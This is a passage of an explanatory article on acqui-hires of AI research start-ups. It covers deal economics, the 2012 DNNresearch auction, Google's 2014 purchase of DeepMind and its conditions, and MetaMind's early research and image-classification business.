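# AI research start-ups bought for their people: DeepMind, MetaMind and those that followed

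## What it means to buy a company for its people

An acqui-hire is the purchase of a company mainly to employ its staff. The buyer has little or no interest in the company's product and often shuts it down. Large technology firms have bought software start-ups this way since the 2000s. Since 2012 they have also bought artificial-intelligence research start-ups, young companies that mainly produce research and have little to sell except their research team. Google bought DNNresearch, a three-person company from the University of Toronto, and then DeepMind, a London laboratory. Salesforce, which makes business software, bought MetaMind in 2016. How long such a group stays independent depends partly on what a buyer offers and who receives the money.

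The word "acqhire" is older than the AI deals. In May 2005 Google, then worth $64.1 billion, bought Dodgeball, a company of two people. To the blogger Rex Hammock this looked more like hiring them with a signing bonus than acquiring a company, and he called it an "acqhire". He had in mind companies with no employees beyond their founders, but others soon applied the word to whole teams, and some now apply it to almost any purchase of a small company. The early deals were small by today's standards. John Coyle, a law professor at the University of North Carolina who interviewed people involved in them, gave a range of $200,000 to $50 million in Carnegie Council's *The Ethics of "Acqui-hires"* (2012). One of his interviewees guessed that the median was $3 million to $6 million.

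### Four ways to get a team

A firm that wants another firm's people can buy the company, hire the people directly, do an acqui-hire or strike a licence-and-hire deal. These routes differ mainly in who gets the money.

In an ordinary takeover, the buyer wants the business, meaning its products, customers and equipment. It pays all shareholders in proportion to their shares and takes on the staff as part of the deal. A company can instead hire a start-up's employees directly, by making job offers to them one by one or to several at once, which Sawicki calls a group hire in *Buying Teams* (2015). Start-up engineers can usually quit whenever they like, so their employer cannot stop them and its investors receive nothing.

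In an acqui-hire, the buyer takes over a whole company to hire its staff, and discards most of what else it owns. Part of the money pays the engineers for joining the buyer. The rest goes to the start-up's shareholders, including investors and any early employees with stock, even employees the buyer has no use for.

In a licence-and-hire deal, a large firm hires a start-up's leaders and staff and pays to license its technology, without buying the company. Competition on the Merits' *Do Reverse Acquihires Really Evade Antitrust Review?* lists the usual parts as pay for the team, a non-exclusive licence, and a promise by the start-up not to sue over the lost staff. Microsoft's deal with the chatbot company Inflection AI in March 2024 became the model. Nearly all of Inflection's roughly seventy employees left for Microsoft, which paid $620 million for the licence and $30 million for the promise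 not to sue, according to Fridman's *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* (2026). Inflection continued under new managers, selling to businesses, and Microsoft did not file the advance notice that US law requires for large acquisitions.

Journalists often use "acqui-hire" for licence-and-hire deals too. Hutchinson (2026), in *The Rise of the Pracquisition*, regards this as a plain mistake, and from an investor's point of view it is. In an acqui-hire the buyer pays the shareholders for their shares, whereas a licence fee goes to the start-up itself. Louis Lehot, a deal lawyer, points out that a licensing deal typically does not count as a sale under the start-up's charter, so shareholders receive none of the fee until the board votes to distribute it, and they then pay a second layer of tax.

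### What a research start-up has to sell

A research start-up usually has no revenue. Competition on the Merits notes that many of the software start-ups in the first acqui-hires had none either, and large firms bought them anyway.

Buyers want a group that already works together. Gabor Cselle, who sold his email start-up reMail to Google in 2010, told Carnegie Council that an executive who wants to build something new can either pull engineers off their current projects, which annoys everybody, or buy a team that has already built something similar. He estimated that an ordinary engineer cost a big company about $250,000 a year and an acqui-hired one perhaps $750,000, which he thought a fair price for a team with a record. Sawicki adds a more theoretical reason. Outsiders have trouble telling who contributed what to joint work, so a buyer who hires only two members of a research group may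 well pick the wrong two.

The team also brings know-how that it never wrote up, such as which experiments failed, which settings make a large training run work, and which half-finished ideas look promising. Fridman treats this knowledge, along with business information, as an AI start-up's most important asset. Much of it is in people's heads, so a buyer who licenses the code without hiring the people gets rather little.

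Anyone can read a start-up's published papers for free, so a buyer does not need to pay for the results in them. The papers are valuable in a sale because they let outsiders judge how good the team is, and so how good its next results, which are not yet public, are likely to be.

Machine-learning researchers publish because their field grew up in universities, where a paper establishes who had an idea first and helps decide who gets the next job. The habit survived the move into companies, since a researcher who stops publishing drops out of sight of peers and future employers, and firms that wanted the best people generally had to let them publish. The papers appear quickly, as free preprints and at a few large annual conferences, and many report scores on public tests that other groups can run for themselves. So a buyer with a few competent researchers of its own can rank a team against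 its rivals before anyone signs a confidentiality agreement. Approaching the team is just as easy: the authors' names are on the first page, often with their email addresses. The founders of DNNresearch had just won the 2012 ImageNet contest, a public test of image recognition, by a wide margin when the bidding for them began. Compare the position of a firm looking over a failing app company in the same year, which had to guess at the engineers' talent from a product that had not caught on. (A good paper still proves little about how a team will do on the buyer's problems.)

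A start-up's funding affects whom a buyer has to persuade. DNNresearch was a professor and two of his students, straight out of a university, while DeepMind was a company from the beginning, and its founders raised venture money to hire researchers. If a company has never taken outside money, the founders and staff probably own all of it, and Cooley GO, a law firm's guide for start-ups, advises buyers to offer whatever will persuade the team. If it has taken venture money, the investors will probably have to approve the deal as well, and they tend to see an acqui-hire as a disappointment.

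### Who gets paid

When a company is sold, the buyer pays the company's shareholders. Founders and staff hold ordinary shares, or options to buy them. These usually vest, meaning that holders earn them gradually over several years and lose the unearned part if they leave. Venture investors hold a different class of share with a liquidation preference, the right to get their money back before founders and staff receive anything for their shares. In the common version, investors take either their money back or their percentage of the price, whichever is more.

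Retention pay is cash or shares that employees of an acquired company receive only if they stay for a set time. Coyle told Carnegie Council that these packages typically vest over three or four years. Legally, retention pay is pay for future work, so the liquidation preference does not apply and investors get none of it.

In an invented example, investors have put $8 million into a research start-up in return for 25% of it and a right to $8 million back. The founders and staff own the other 75%. A buyer offers $60 million. The company has twenty researchers, so the price per head (the total price divided by the number of people the deal brings) is $3 million. The buyer can pay the whole $60 million for shares, or half for shares and half as retention pay.

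| | $60m for shares | $30m for shares, $30m retention pay |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | $15m | $8m |
| Team, at closing | $45m | $22m |
| Team, only by staying | nothing | $30m |
| Team, total | $45m | $52m |

If only $30 million is paid for shares, the investors' 25% comes to $7.5 million, so they take their $8 million back instead. The buyer still spends $60 million, but $7 million has moved from the investors to the team, and the team now has $30 million in pay as a reason to stay. The buyer and the team can both gain at the investors' expense by calling part of the price pay.

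The shared interest ends once the sum for shares drops below $32 million. From there down to $8 million, the investors receive a fixed $8 million. If the buyer shifts more money into retention pay within that range, the team's total stays at $52 million, but more of it depends on staying. A team member who plans to quit the day after closing would much prefer the all-shares deal.

Tax also eats into the team's gain. In the United States wages bear a higher rate than long-held shares. At the top federal rates of 37% and 20%, leaving aside state tax and smaller levies, the team in the example keeps $36 million from the all-shares deal and $36.5 million from the split one. The investors have given up $7 million to make the team half a million better off. (The buyer does get to deduct the pay from its own taxable profits, which it cannot do with the price of shares.)

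Retention pay can sometimes help investors rather than shortchange them. In an example that the lawyer Joseph Morrison gives in LeadDev's *How big tech is winning the battle for AI talent* (2025), investors have put $10 million into a company that is now worth $2 million. Their liquidation preference entitles them to the entire $2 million, so the founders would get nothing from a sale and have no reason to agree to one. The company then goes on losing value until it folds. A signing bonus or a multi-year contract gives the founders a reason to sell, and the investors recover something.

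### Why not simply hire them?

A buyer that acquires a start-up for its people pays both the shareholders and the engineers it wants to keep. If it hired the engineers directly as a group, it would not have to pay the shareholders, and could share that money with the engineers. In *Acqui-hiring* (2013), the first academic study of the practice, Coyle and Polsky try to explain why buyers so often buy the company instead. The choice is most puzzling in California, where courts refuse to enforce contracts that bar an employee from joining a competitor. Law firms there hire whole groups of lawyers from one another without buying the firms.

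Coyle and Polsky interviewed founders, investors, buyers and lawyers, and concluded that engineers sell their company, instead of simply quitting to work for the buyer, mainly for social reasons. An engineer who walks out on investors will probably want to start another company one day. Those investors will refuse to fund it, and will give a bad reference, or none, to any other fund that asks. Venture capitalists do not sue founders, one interviewee said. "They keep a list. And they tell their friends" (Primack, 2012, *Attack of the acqui-hires*). The sanctions extend to private life, including who gets invited to birthday parties. Some engineers also feel loyal to the people who first believed in them. Vanity is another reason. Coyle observed that telling friends in a bar that you sold your company to Google goes over much better than telling them you abandoned it for a job there.

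Buyers have their own reasons to agree to a purchase. A large technology firm deals with the same venture funds repeatedly, and one of them may own the next company it wants. A purchase also helps with the buyer's existing engineers, who would resent a newcomer on three times their salary but may accept that the firm "had to" buy out the newcomer's shares. Sawicki doubts that this works for long, since the existing engineers can see that the firm threw the start-up's assets away.

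Tax is a secondary reason. Money that an engineer receives for shares counts as a capital gain, which is taxed at a lower rate than wages, so the engineer gives up less by sharing with the investors than the headline figures suggest. The saving may not survive a challenge, since Polsky told Primack that the US tax authorities would have a strong argument for treating most of these payments as ordinary income.

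The risk of lawsuits plays a limited part in this account, because investors have weak claims under Californian law and dislike suing anyway. Deals do include a release from legal claims, though Primack calls this a façade that helps to justify the payment. Sawicki reasonably objects that engineers normally sign over their inventions to the start-up, so a firm that hires them away does not get the patents. He traced patent records for sixty-three acqui-hires from 2011 and 2012 and found that the patents almost always went to the buyer along with the engineers, even though the buyer discarded nearly everything else. He cannot say whether buyers wanted to use the patents or only to protect themselves, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that they buy start-ups only out of courtesy. Morrison thinks legal protection matters a lot in AI, where an engineer's ideas are hard to separate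 from a former employer's property and a purchase settles the dispute in advance.

How well does all this fit the research start-ups? Only in part, I think is the honest verdict to draw from the evidence.

Most of the companies that Coyle and Polsky studied could not have raised more money and would have closed if they had not been sold, so a token payment and a face-saving announcement suited everyone. DNNresearch and DeepMind each had more than one potential buyer, so their owners could insist on a substantial price. Both companies were also outside California, in Toronto and London, where the Californian rule behind the puzzle did not apply, and Coyle and Polsky limited their claims to Silicon Valley start-ups with Californian buyers.

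In *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power*, the economists Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke (2025) model a less flattering motive, in which the buyer wants to eliminate the start-up as a rival employer. Hiring one specialist away leaves the start-up able to bid for the others, but buying the start-up removes the specialists' best alternative, so the buyer can pay them less from then on. The argument is strongest where very few firms want a given skill. It is weaker for star AI researchers, because several rich companies compete for them.

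Coyle and Polsky found no settled rule for dividing the price between engineers and investors, but they expected one to emerge in which investors would get their money back and the engineers would keep the rest. The invented example follows that rule, with investors getting exactly $8 million. When Amazon hired the founders of the AI company Adept in 2024, in a licence-and-hire deal rather than an acqui-hire, the investors also recovered only what they had put in, $414 million, according to Hutchinson. Google's deal with Character.AI that August returned about two and a half times the investors' money.

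## The sales of DNNresearch and DeepMind, 2012 to 2014

The sale of DNNresearch began with a contest. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and from 2010 researchers competed each year to write software that could name what a photograph showed. The software had five guesses per photograph from a thousand categories, and the organisers counted an error if all five were wrong. In September 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto professor who had worked on artificial intelligence since the early 1970s, won the contest with his graduate students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. Their program, AlexNet, had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for its nearest rival, according to Tag1's *What the AI insiders knew*. The winning error rate had fallen by only two or three percentage points the year before.

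AlexNet was a neural network, a program made of layers of simple units with millions of adjustable numbers linking them. To train it, the researchers fed it a labelled picture, measured how wrong its answer was, and shifted every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeated this many times over a very large set of pictures, without anyone writing a rule for what a dog looks like. Neural networks date from the 1950s, but most researchers had given up on them by 2000. *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (Metz, 2021) reports that those who persisted often avoided the words "neural network" in their papers so as not to put off their colleagues.

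Krizhevsky trained the network on cheap equipment, two graphics processors in his bedroom at his parents' house, as Hinton recalled at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, according to TeamDay's summary, *Hinton & Jeff Dean*. Any large technology firm could have bought the same hardware, but the firms lacked people who could get such a network to train. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, estimated in MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014) that the world had about fifty experts in deep learning, the field that works with many-layered networks, and many of them were still students.

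### A company with nothing to sell

Days after Hinton and his two graduate students published their paper on the result, Kai Yu, a researcher at the Chinese internet company Baidu, emailed Hinton. Yu introduced him to a Baidu vice president, who offered $12 million to hire all three for a few years. Hinton asked whether he could look for other offers before accepting. Baidu agreed, although two of its American rivals were already calling his office.

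Hinton then set up DNNresearch, which had three employees, no product and no plan to make one. Its website showed only the company's name. Metz reports that Hinton had concluded firms would pay far more to acquire a company than to hire a few people out of a university. According to TeamDay's summary of his remarks at NeurIPS in 2025, Hinton said that he and his colleagues had incorporated to get acquisition money instead of salary money, because "one's 10 times bigger than the other".

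Hinton and his two students cost more as a company than they would have as individual hires. Coyle and Polsky's main explanation for acqui-hires, that people want to avoid offending their investors, does not apply because DNNresearch had no investors. The risk of resentment among the buyer's existing staff does apply, since paying a graduate student several million dollars a year would have caused trouble in any research department. Employees compare the price of an acquisition with the prices of other acquisitions, and by that standard a few tens of millions of dollars was unremarkable. Selling a company also meant selling the three as a unit, so a buyer could not hire Hinton without the students or try to get the students cheaply.

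Hinton asked a Toronto lawyer how to get the highest price for a business with almost no history. The lawyer suggested either hiring a professional negotiator, which risked angering potential buyers, or holding an auction. Hinton chose the auction.

### The auction at Lake Tahoe

The bidding for DNNresearch took place in December 2012 at Lake Tahoe, during the field's main annual conference (then called NIPS, now NeurIPS). Hinton ran it from his hotel room. The bidders were Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, then a little-known two-year-old start-up in London.

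Each day Hinton set a time for the next round, and the companies sent their bids by email. After each bid, the others had one hour from the email's time stamp to raise the price by at least $1 million, or the auction ended. Because each new bid restarted the hour, a company could not win with a last-second offer, but the next bid still usually arrived only a minute or two before the deadline. At that pace, going from Baidu's original $12 million to $44 million in minimum raises would have taken about thirty-two hours of bidding, which is probably why Hinton later cut the window to thirty minutes.

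Hinton also hid the bidders' names from one another, so a company could see a bid of $30 million but not whether it came from a direct competitor. Microsoft guessed that Google was bidding and complained before the auction that Hinton was taking bids through Gmail, Google's own email service, but both sides dropped the matter. The secrecy held after the auction, when Yu and a Microsoft researcher, Li Deng, sat together on a flight to Beijing and discussed deep learning for hours without either admitting his part in the bidding.

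DeepMind had far less cash than the other bidders, so it offered its own shares, and it soon dropped out. Accounts of Microsoft's bidding differ. In Metz's 2021 account, Microsoft left before the price passed $20 million, returned, and gave up for good at about $22 million. In *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), it left after $30 million, rejoined at $37 million and then left again. The later account draws on documents from the auction and is probably more accurate. If so, three very large companies were still interested at more than three times Baidu's first offer.

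Google and Baidu kept bidding, to $42 million, $43 million and $44 million. Close to midnight, Hinton suspended the auction so that he could sleep. The next day he emailed to delay the restart, and about an hour later he emailed again to say that the auction was over. He had decided to sell to Google. The Google bidders thought he was joking, because the price was still rising.

In a rising auction the winner normally pays slightly more than the runner-up was willing to pay. Hinton stopped the bidding before the runner-up reached its limit, so buyers would have paid at least $44 million for the three of them, and nobody knows how much higher Baidu or Google would have gone. Even so, the price came to $14.7 million per person, and the total was nearly four times Baidu's first offer of $12 million. That is well short of Hinton's factor of ten, though Baidu's first offer was not an ordinary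 salary offer.

### Why Google

Hinton and his students cared more about finding a good home for the research than about getting the last few million dollars. Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, told MIT Technology Review that the company had offered Hinton the chance to run models a hundred times bigger than anyone else's. Hinton also already knew Google. *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation*, an account of the NeurIPS discussion by its moderator (Jacobs, 2025), mentions Hinton's time as a "64-year-old intern" under Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers. Since Hinton turned sixty-five in the week of the auction, the internship must have come first. That same evening, Dean and Alan Eustace, Google's head of engineering, took Hinton and the students to dinner, mainly to get a look at the students, whom they had never met.

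Baidu was at a disadvantage whatever it bid, because Hinton could not work regularly in Beijing. His back kept him from flying on commercial airlines, and he had travelled from Toronto to Lake Tahoe by bus, train and taxi, lying down where he could. Yu had guessed that Hinton would pick an American company. Metz reports that Yu was content with the outcome because the bidding had made Baidu's leaders see how much deep learning mattered.

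Krizhevsky and Sutskever moved to Google, while Hinton divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto. The deal supported his remaining graduate students there and protected their freedom to choose their research. The university's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* adds that Google had recently given his group $600,000 and that the university's partnerships office helped to complete the sale. The announcement did not mention a price. Hinton had signed confidentiality agreements with Google, Microsoft and Baidu, and DeepMind's part in the auction became public only with Metz's account in 2021.

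### DeepMind before the sale

DeepMind lost the auction but learned from it what its own staff might be worth. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, founded the company in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything a human brain can do. Few outsiders knew much about the company, and when Google bought it, some reporters gave its founding date as 2011 and others as 2012.

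Hassabis spent a year preparing for his first meeting with Peter Thiel, an American technology investor, and planned to open with chess, which he knew Thiel loved. Thiel and his venture fund became DeepMind's first major investors, putting in £1.4 million (about $2.25 million at the time). Elon Musk, who ran the rocket company SpaceX, invested later, after Hassabis pointed out to him that superintelligent machines could follow people to a colony on Mars. Metz and colleagues write that Musk invested to be closer to the technology. Daily Research News' *Google Buys AI Start-Up DeepMind* (2014) lists other backers, including Jaan Tallinn, a developer of the calling service Skype, and the venture firm Horizons Ventures. DeepMind had reportedly raised more than $50 million by the time of the sale, according to domain-b's *Google to buy London-based artificial intelligence company DeepMind* (2014).

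The company's main result was a program that learned to play Atari video games. Its researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards, here the points on the screen, without being told which action was right. Bengio compared this to giving students their grades without saying what was wrong with their answers. Learning this way is difficult because points often arrive long after the move that earned them.

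DeepMind's program dealt with this by estimating a quantity that researchers write as Q(s, a), the total future score that a player can expect after taking action a in situation s. A neural network took in the recent images from the screen and produced one estimate for each possible joystick move. Suppose that the program makes a move, earns r points, and sees a new situation s′. Training then pushes the old estimate Q(s, a) towards

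r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

which is the points just earned plus the best estimate available from the new situation. The factor γ is slightly below one, so points in the distant future count for a little less. If a move leads to a situation that the program already rates highly, the move's own rating rises, and in this way credit for a point passes backwards, step by step, to the earlier moves that made it possible. To play, the program mostly picks the move with the highest estimate, and occasionally a random one so that it keeps discovering new things.

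In December 2013 DeepMind published results for a program that played seven video games. It played Breakout, Enduro and Pong better than an expert human, but did worse than people at Q*bert and Space Invaders, where good play requires planning further ahead. The result looked like a small step towards a general learner because the researchers used the same design for all seven games and put none of the game rules in the code.

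Specialists were impressed by DeepMind but did not think it was far ahead of the field. In *What is going on with DeepMind and Google?*, the machine-learning researcher Mikio Braun judged the demonstration close to the published state of the art and doubted that the company was nearer to "solving AI" than anybody else. He thought much more highly of the staff, who included Alex Graves, a leading researcher on speech recognition, and Martin Riedmiller, a professor from Freiburg who had applied reinforcement learning to physical machines. Bengio estimated that about a dozen of the world's fifty deep-learning experts worked at DeepMind, which had about fifty people. He thought this was Google's main reason for buying the company.

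### Why the money became hard to find

Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, which he believed was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. By the end of 2012, staying independent was getting expensive. *Book review*, a LessWrong post reviewing Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), gives two reasons why Thiel stopped investing around then: DeepMind had become too costly, and AI had become too mainstream for an investor who liked unpopular ideas. The reviewer finds the second reason bizarre for 2012. It does seem early, but Thiel had backed the company partly because hardly anyone else would.

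DeepMind had no revenue, and its main cost, staff pay, was rising. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, soon compared the pay of deep-learning experts with that of first-year NFL quarterbacks, which meant seven figures. A staff of fifty at an assumed $200,000 each, including offices and equipment, would cost $10 million a year, so $50 million would last five years. If twelve of them had to be paid $1 million each to keep them from leaving, the annual cost would rise to almost $20 million and the money would last about two and a half years. The Lake Tahoe auction therefore raised both DeepMind's staff costs and the price a buyer would pay for the company.

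Hassabis also disliked fundraising, which took him away from research. The LessWrong reviewer points out that OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enough money as independent companies, so staying independent was possible, though hard. But both raised their billions after 2018, from investors who had watched several years of progress. In 2013 Hassabis had one Atari program and a lead investor who had lost interest.

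### Google, Facebook and Musk

Metz and colleagues, citing three people familiar with the matter, date the first approaches from Google and Facebook to the end of 2012. Mallaby, who gives the most detailed account of the negotiation, says it began later. His timing fits Facebook better, because Facebook did not set up a deep-learning group until September 2013.

Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, led the deal himself, according to the Re/code report that Payne (2014) quotes in *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind*. Musk may have helped to start it by boasting to Page about his investment in DeepMind, and Page had seen the Atari program at work. According to Mallaby, Page argued that to pay for AGI on his own, Hassabis would first have to build a very large and profitable company, which could take up most of his career, when he could instead use the one Page had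 already built. This was a strong argument for a founder who cared mainly about the science, but it left largely open who would control the result. Hassabis had wanted independence for that reason, and he was not enthusiastic about joining Google.

Facebook instead offered a low price for DeepMind's shares and large signing bonuses for the people it wanted. Like retention pay, the bonuses would have gone to the team, not to outside investors. This probably explains why accounts of the bidding seem to conflict. eWeek's *Google Adds Yet Another AI Acquisition in UK's DeepMind* (2014) says that Google beat Facebook in a bidding war, while Metz and colleagues say that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, offered the founders a bigger payout than Google did. Both can be true if Google offered more for the shares and Facebook offered more in bonuses.

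There were problems with Facebook besides money. Hassabis sounded out Zuckerberg on how much AI mattered to him, and came away thinking that Zuckerberg did not understand that it was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Zuckerberg also refused the conditions the founders wanted to attach to a sale.

Meanwhile Facebook was recruiting researchers directly. In December 2013 it announced that Yann LeCun of New York University would run its new AI laboratory. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio are widely regarded as the originators of deep learning, and only Bengio was still a full-time academic. Zuckerberg attended that month's NIPS conference with uniformed guards, which annoyed some of the scientists there. Facebook also approached Koray Kavukcuoglu, a DeepMind researcher who had studied under LeCun and helped write Torch7, a widely used software library for neural networks. Braun wondered,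 half seriously, whether Google was buying DeepMind partly to keep Facebook from hiring all three people who wrote the library, since the other two also had close ties to LeCun.

An approach like this directly threatened DeepMind's value, since each researcher who left would have made the company worth less to the next buyer. People at the conference told Braun that Facebook's talks with DeepMind had ended without a deal, perhaps because Facebook wanted a few of the staff rather than the whole company. A low share price with high bonuses would suggest the same.

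Google had its own doubts, so Jeff Dean inspected DeepMind's code. A published paper shows that a method worked at least once, but not whether the software is sound enough for other engineers to build on or works only with its authors' help. This matters to a buyer planning to put a research team on its own computers.

Musk made a late attempt to buy DeepMind in early 2014. Sources disagree about whether his offer or Google's promised the company more freedom. They mostly agree that Hassabis turned Musk down because Google could promise enough compute (the computing power used to train AI models) and Musk could not. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Demis Hassabis Ignored Elon Musk and Sold DeepMind to Google* (2026) gives the same reason.

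### Ten million dollars a scientist

Google based its opening offer on what Mallaby calls a price-per-engineer model, multiplying the number of scientists it wanted, thirty to forty, by about $10 million. DeepMind's founders asked for about twice as much, and the two sides settled on $650 million. The table shows the calculation for three possible head counts.

| Scientists counted | Opening offer at $10m each | Twice that | $650m per scientist |
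|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $300m | $600m | $21.7m |
| 35 | $350m | $700m | $18.6m |
| 40 | $400m | $800m | $16.3m |

If DeepMind had thirty scientists, double Google's opening offer would have been less than the final price of $650 million, so it probably had closer to forty or asked for somewhat more than double. Either way, DeepMind did well in the negotiation, since even with forty scientists the final price was closer to its own figure than to Google's.

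The model is crude because it gives no value to code, patents or the Atari result, and it values a scientist two years out of a doctorate the same as a leader of the field. But it made sense for a buyer that wanted people and had no product to value. The $10 million is harder to explain. It equals ten years' salary at $1 million a year, and Google would still have to pay salaries after buying the company. Google was evidently paying for something beyond the individuals, perhaps for having them together and for keeping them away from Facebook. It had also just paid $14.7 million per person for DNNresearch, although that was for Hinton and two students he had picked.

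The price per person depends heavily on which staff are counted. At $650 million, it is $13 million each for the whole staff, which Bengio estimated at about fifty. It is $8.7 million each for the seventy-five employees that eWeek reported, and $54 million each for only the dozen deep-learning experts Bengio counted. Braun at first disbelieved the rumoured $500 million, but came to think it justified, reasoning that researchers of this calibre numbered in the low hundreds worldwide and Google might be getting fifty of them.

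Google could afford DeepMind, having agreed two weeks earlier to pay about five times as much, $3.2 billion, for Nest, a maker of thermostats. DeepMind sold for up to thirteen times the total it had raised, a good result for its investors, including the one who had declined to put in more.

### Why the newspapers gave three prices

Google confirmed the purchase on 26 January 2014 but would not say what it had paid. The technology site Re/code reported $400 million, though Rediff's *Google to buy artificial intelligence company DeepMind* (2014) noted that Re/code did not disclose its source. The same day, *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) put the price at more than $500 million. Other outlets treated the two figures as the ends of a range. The French news agency AFP, for instance, reported in *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014)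 that the deal was worth between $400 million and $500 million.

The Guardian's headline gave the price as £400 million, according to a list of that week's coverage by CBMM (2014), a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that counted DeepMind as an industrial partner. This was close to the $650 million that later accounts settled on, although it looks like Re/code's $400 million with the wrong currency sign. City A.M.'s *Google snaps up UK artificial intelligence company DeepMind for $400m* converted $400 million to £242 million, a rate of about $1.65 to the pound, and at that rate £400 million is $660 million.

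Re/code's lower number is harder to explain. It equals forty scientists at $10 million each, the top of Google's opening range, so Re/code's source may have known only about the first offer. Or the source may have left out money that depended on staff staying, which people do not always count as part of a purchase price. These are guesses, and no one has published the contract.

### What DeepMind asked for besides money

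The founders sold on the conditions that DeepMind would stay in London, that nobody could use its technology for military purposes, and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists would oversee any AGI it built. Suleyman pressed hardest for the board. Efrati reported the plan for the board within hours of the deal and called it an unusual step.

Google's reasons for agreeing are not on record, but the bidding explains much of its decision. Facebook was offering the founders more money but refusing the conditions, so Google could win by accepting them, without matching Facebook's bonuses. The promises restricted it little in 2014, because DeepMind had no product that an army could buy, and AGI seemed so far off that a board to oversee it would have nothing to decide for years. Bengio, asked at the time whether people should worry about a company having true AI, said that the industry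 was still far from it.

Letting DeepMind stay in London was a similar bargain. Google was buying a group that worked well together, and moving it to California would have given each member a reason to reconsider. Hinton had just obtained much the same arrangement for himself in Toronto.

The military clause constrained Google a little more than it might seem. In December 2013 Google had bought Boston Dynamics, which built robots for the American armed forces, and eWeek was already speculating about what the two companies could produce together. The clause ruled out combining them for military customers. Google's agreement suggests that it had no such plan, or at least that Page valued DeepMind more than the option.

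The conditions also depended on Google's willingness to keep them, and not all of them survived the following decade. Before the sale, DeepMind had outside shareholders with their own reasons to watch what it did. Google bought every share, including Musk's. He had invested to stay close to the technology, and after the sale he had a profit but no longer had a say in it.

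## MetaMind and the other research start-ups bought from 2014 to 2022

Marc Benioff invested in MetaMind in 2014, and Salesforce, which he ran, bought it in April 2016 for a small fraction of DeepMind's price. He therefore kept his say over the company after the sale, unlike Musk, who had invested in DeepMind. Salesforce built a research lab around the team, and the lab still publishes in 2026, six years after its founder left. Google, Twitter, Uber, Microsoft, Apple and ServiceNow bought similar companies in the same period, with more mixed results.

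### Socher's networks for language

Richard Socher, MetaMind's founder, came from Germany, where he studied language technology. He told VentureBeat that he found the field short on mathematics. He switched to computer vision and co-wrote the 2009 paper that introduced ImageNet, the collection of photographs on which Hinton's students later made their name. At Stanford, where he earned his doctorate, he heard Professor Andrew Ng talk about deep learning for images. Socher liked the ideas but thought they did not yet suit language, so he began adapting them.

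The difficulty with language is that words change one another's meaning. Many programs that judged whether a film review was favourable did little more than weigh up its words, counting "good" as a plus and "awful" as a minus, and a phrase like "not very good" defeated them. Socher represented each word as a vector (a list of numbers) and trained a neural network to merge two vectors into one of the same length. Because the output has the same form as the inputs, the network can use it as an input to the next merger. It can combine "very" with "good", and then combine the result with "not". This is why he called it a recursive neural network. The basic step is

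p = f(W[a; b])

where a and b are the two vectors, [a; b] is the same two laid end to end, W is a table of adjustable numbers that stays the same at every step, and f squashes each result into the range from −1 to 1. A simple classifier then reads p and predicts how favourable the phrase is.

In this version a and b contribute separately to a sum, so "not" pushes the result in much the same direction whatever word follows it. But "not" should make "good" worse and "bad" better. In 2013 Socher and his colleagues added terms that multiply the numbers in a by the numbers in b, so that one word can alter the effect of the other. They also paid people online to rate 215,154 phrases from 11,855 sentences of film reviews, so that the network could learn from ratings of each part of a sentence as well as the whole. The best accuracy at telling favourable sentences from unfavourable ones rose from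 80% to 85.4%.

Elite computer science departments wanted to hire Richard Socher, according to KDnuggets' *MetaMind Mastermind Richard Socher* (2015). He changed his mind about an academic career because of his job as head teaching assistant on a Stanford machine-learning course with more than 300 students. Every few minutes somebody brought him a project from a different field, and he concluded that the demand would be enormous. He also turned down offers from large companies.

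### What MetaMind sold

Socher went to Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm, for money. The firm's chief technology officer, Sven Strohband, joined him as MetaMind's first chief executive. The company launched publicly in December 2014, four months after it was founded, with ten employees and $8 million from Khosla Ventures and Benioff. Yoshua Bengio and Chris Manning, a Stanford professor who worked on language, were advisers.

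Visitors to MetaMind's website could upload labelled pictures or a spreadsheet of labelled text. The service trained a classifier on them and returned a few lines of code to paste into an application. In its launch announcement, MetaMind (2014) suggested uses from spotting cancer in mammograms to pricing a used car from photographs. Like a university group, it also reported test scores. Its food classifier correctly named the dish in 79% of pictures, against 56% for the best published method. By its own figures, the company's system was up to 0.8 percentage points behind Google's winning entry on ImageNet, though it claimed in the same announcement to do "just as well".

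By October 2015 Socher had become chief executive, and the company was concentrating on custom image classifiers for large firms. It found a market among companies that wanted customers to log their meals by photograph. At a conference that month he showed a classifier that had learned to recognise Teslas from seven to ten pictures. It used transfer learning, in which engineers first train a network on a million ImageNet photographs to teach it general features such as edges, wheels and windows, and then adjust it slightly for the new category. Transfer learning has obvious limits. After one journalist trained a cat-or-dog classifier on three pictures of the same grey cat on brown grass, it labelled a dog on brown grass as a cat.

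MetaMind had won its reputation with research on language but was earning its money from an image service. The service relied on convolutional networks, the kind Yann LeCun had developed and AlexNet had made famous, and Google and Microsoft had more people working on those than MetaMind did. A customer who only wanted a good food classifier had little reason to pay extra for Socher's papers, though a company that wanted a research team would value them.

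### Dynamic memory networks

MetaMind's best-known paper appeared in June 2015 and describes a dynamic memory network, a program that answers questions about a text. Socher told KDnuggets that it began with the almost trivial insight that researchers can treat any language task as answering a question, such as whether a reviewer liked a film or which part of speech each word is. A program that can answer questions in general could then handle these tasks without a separate design for each.

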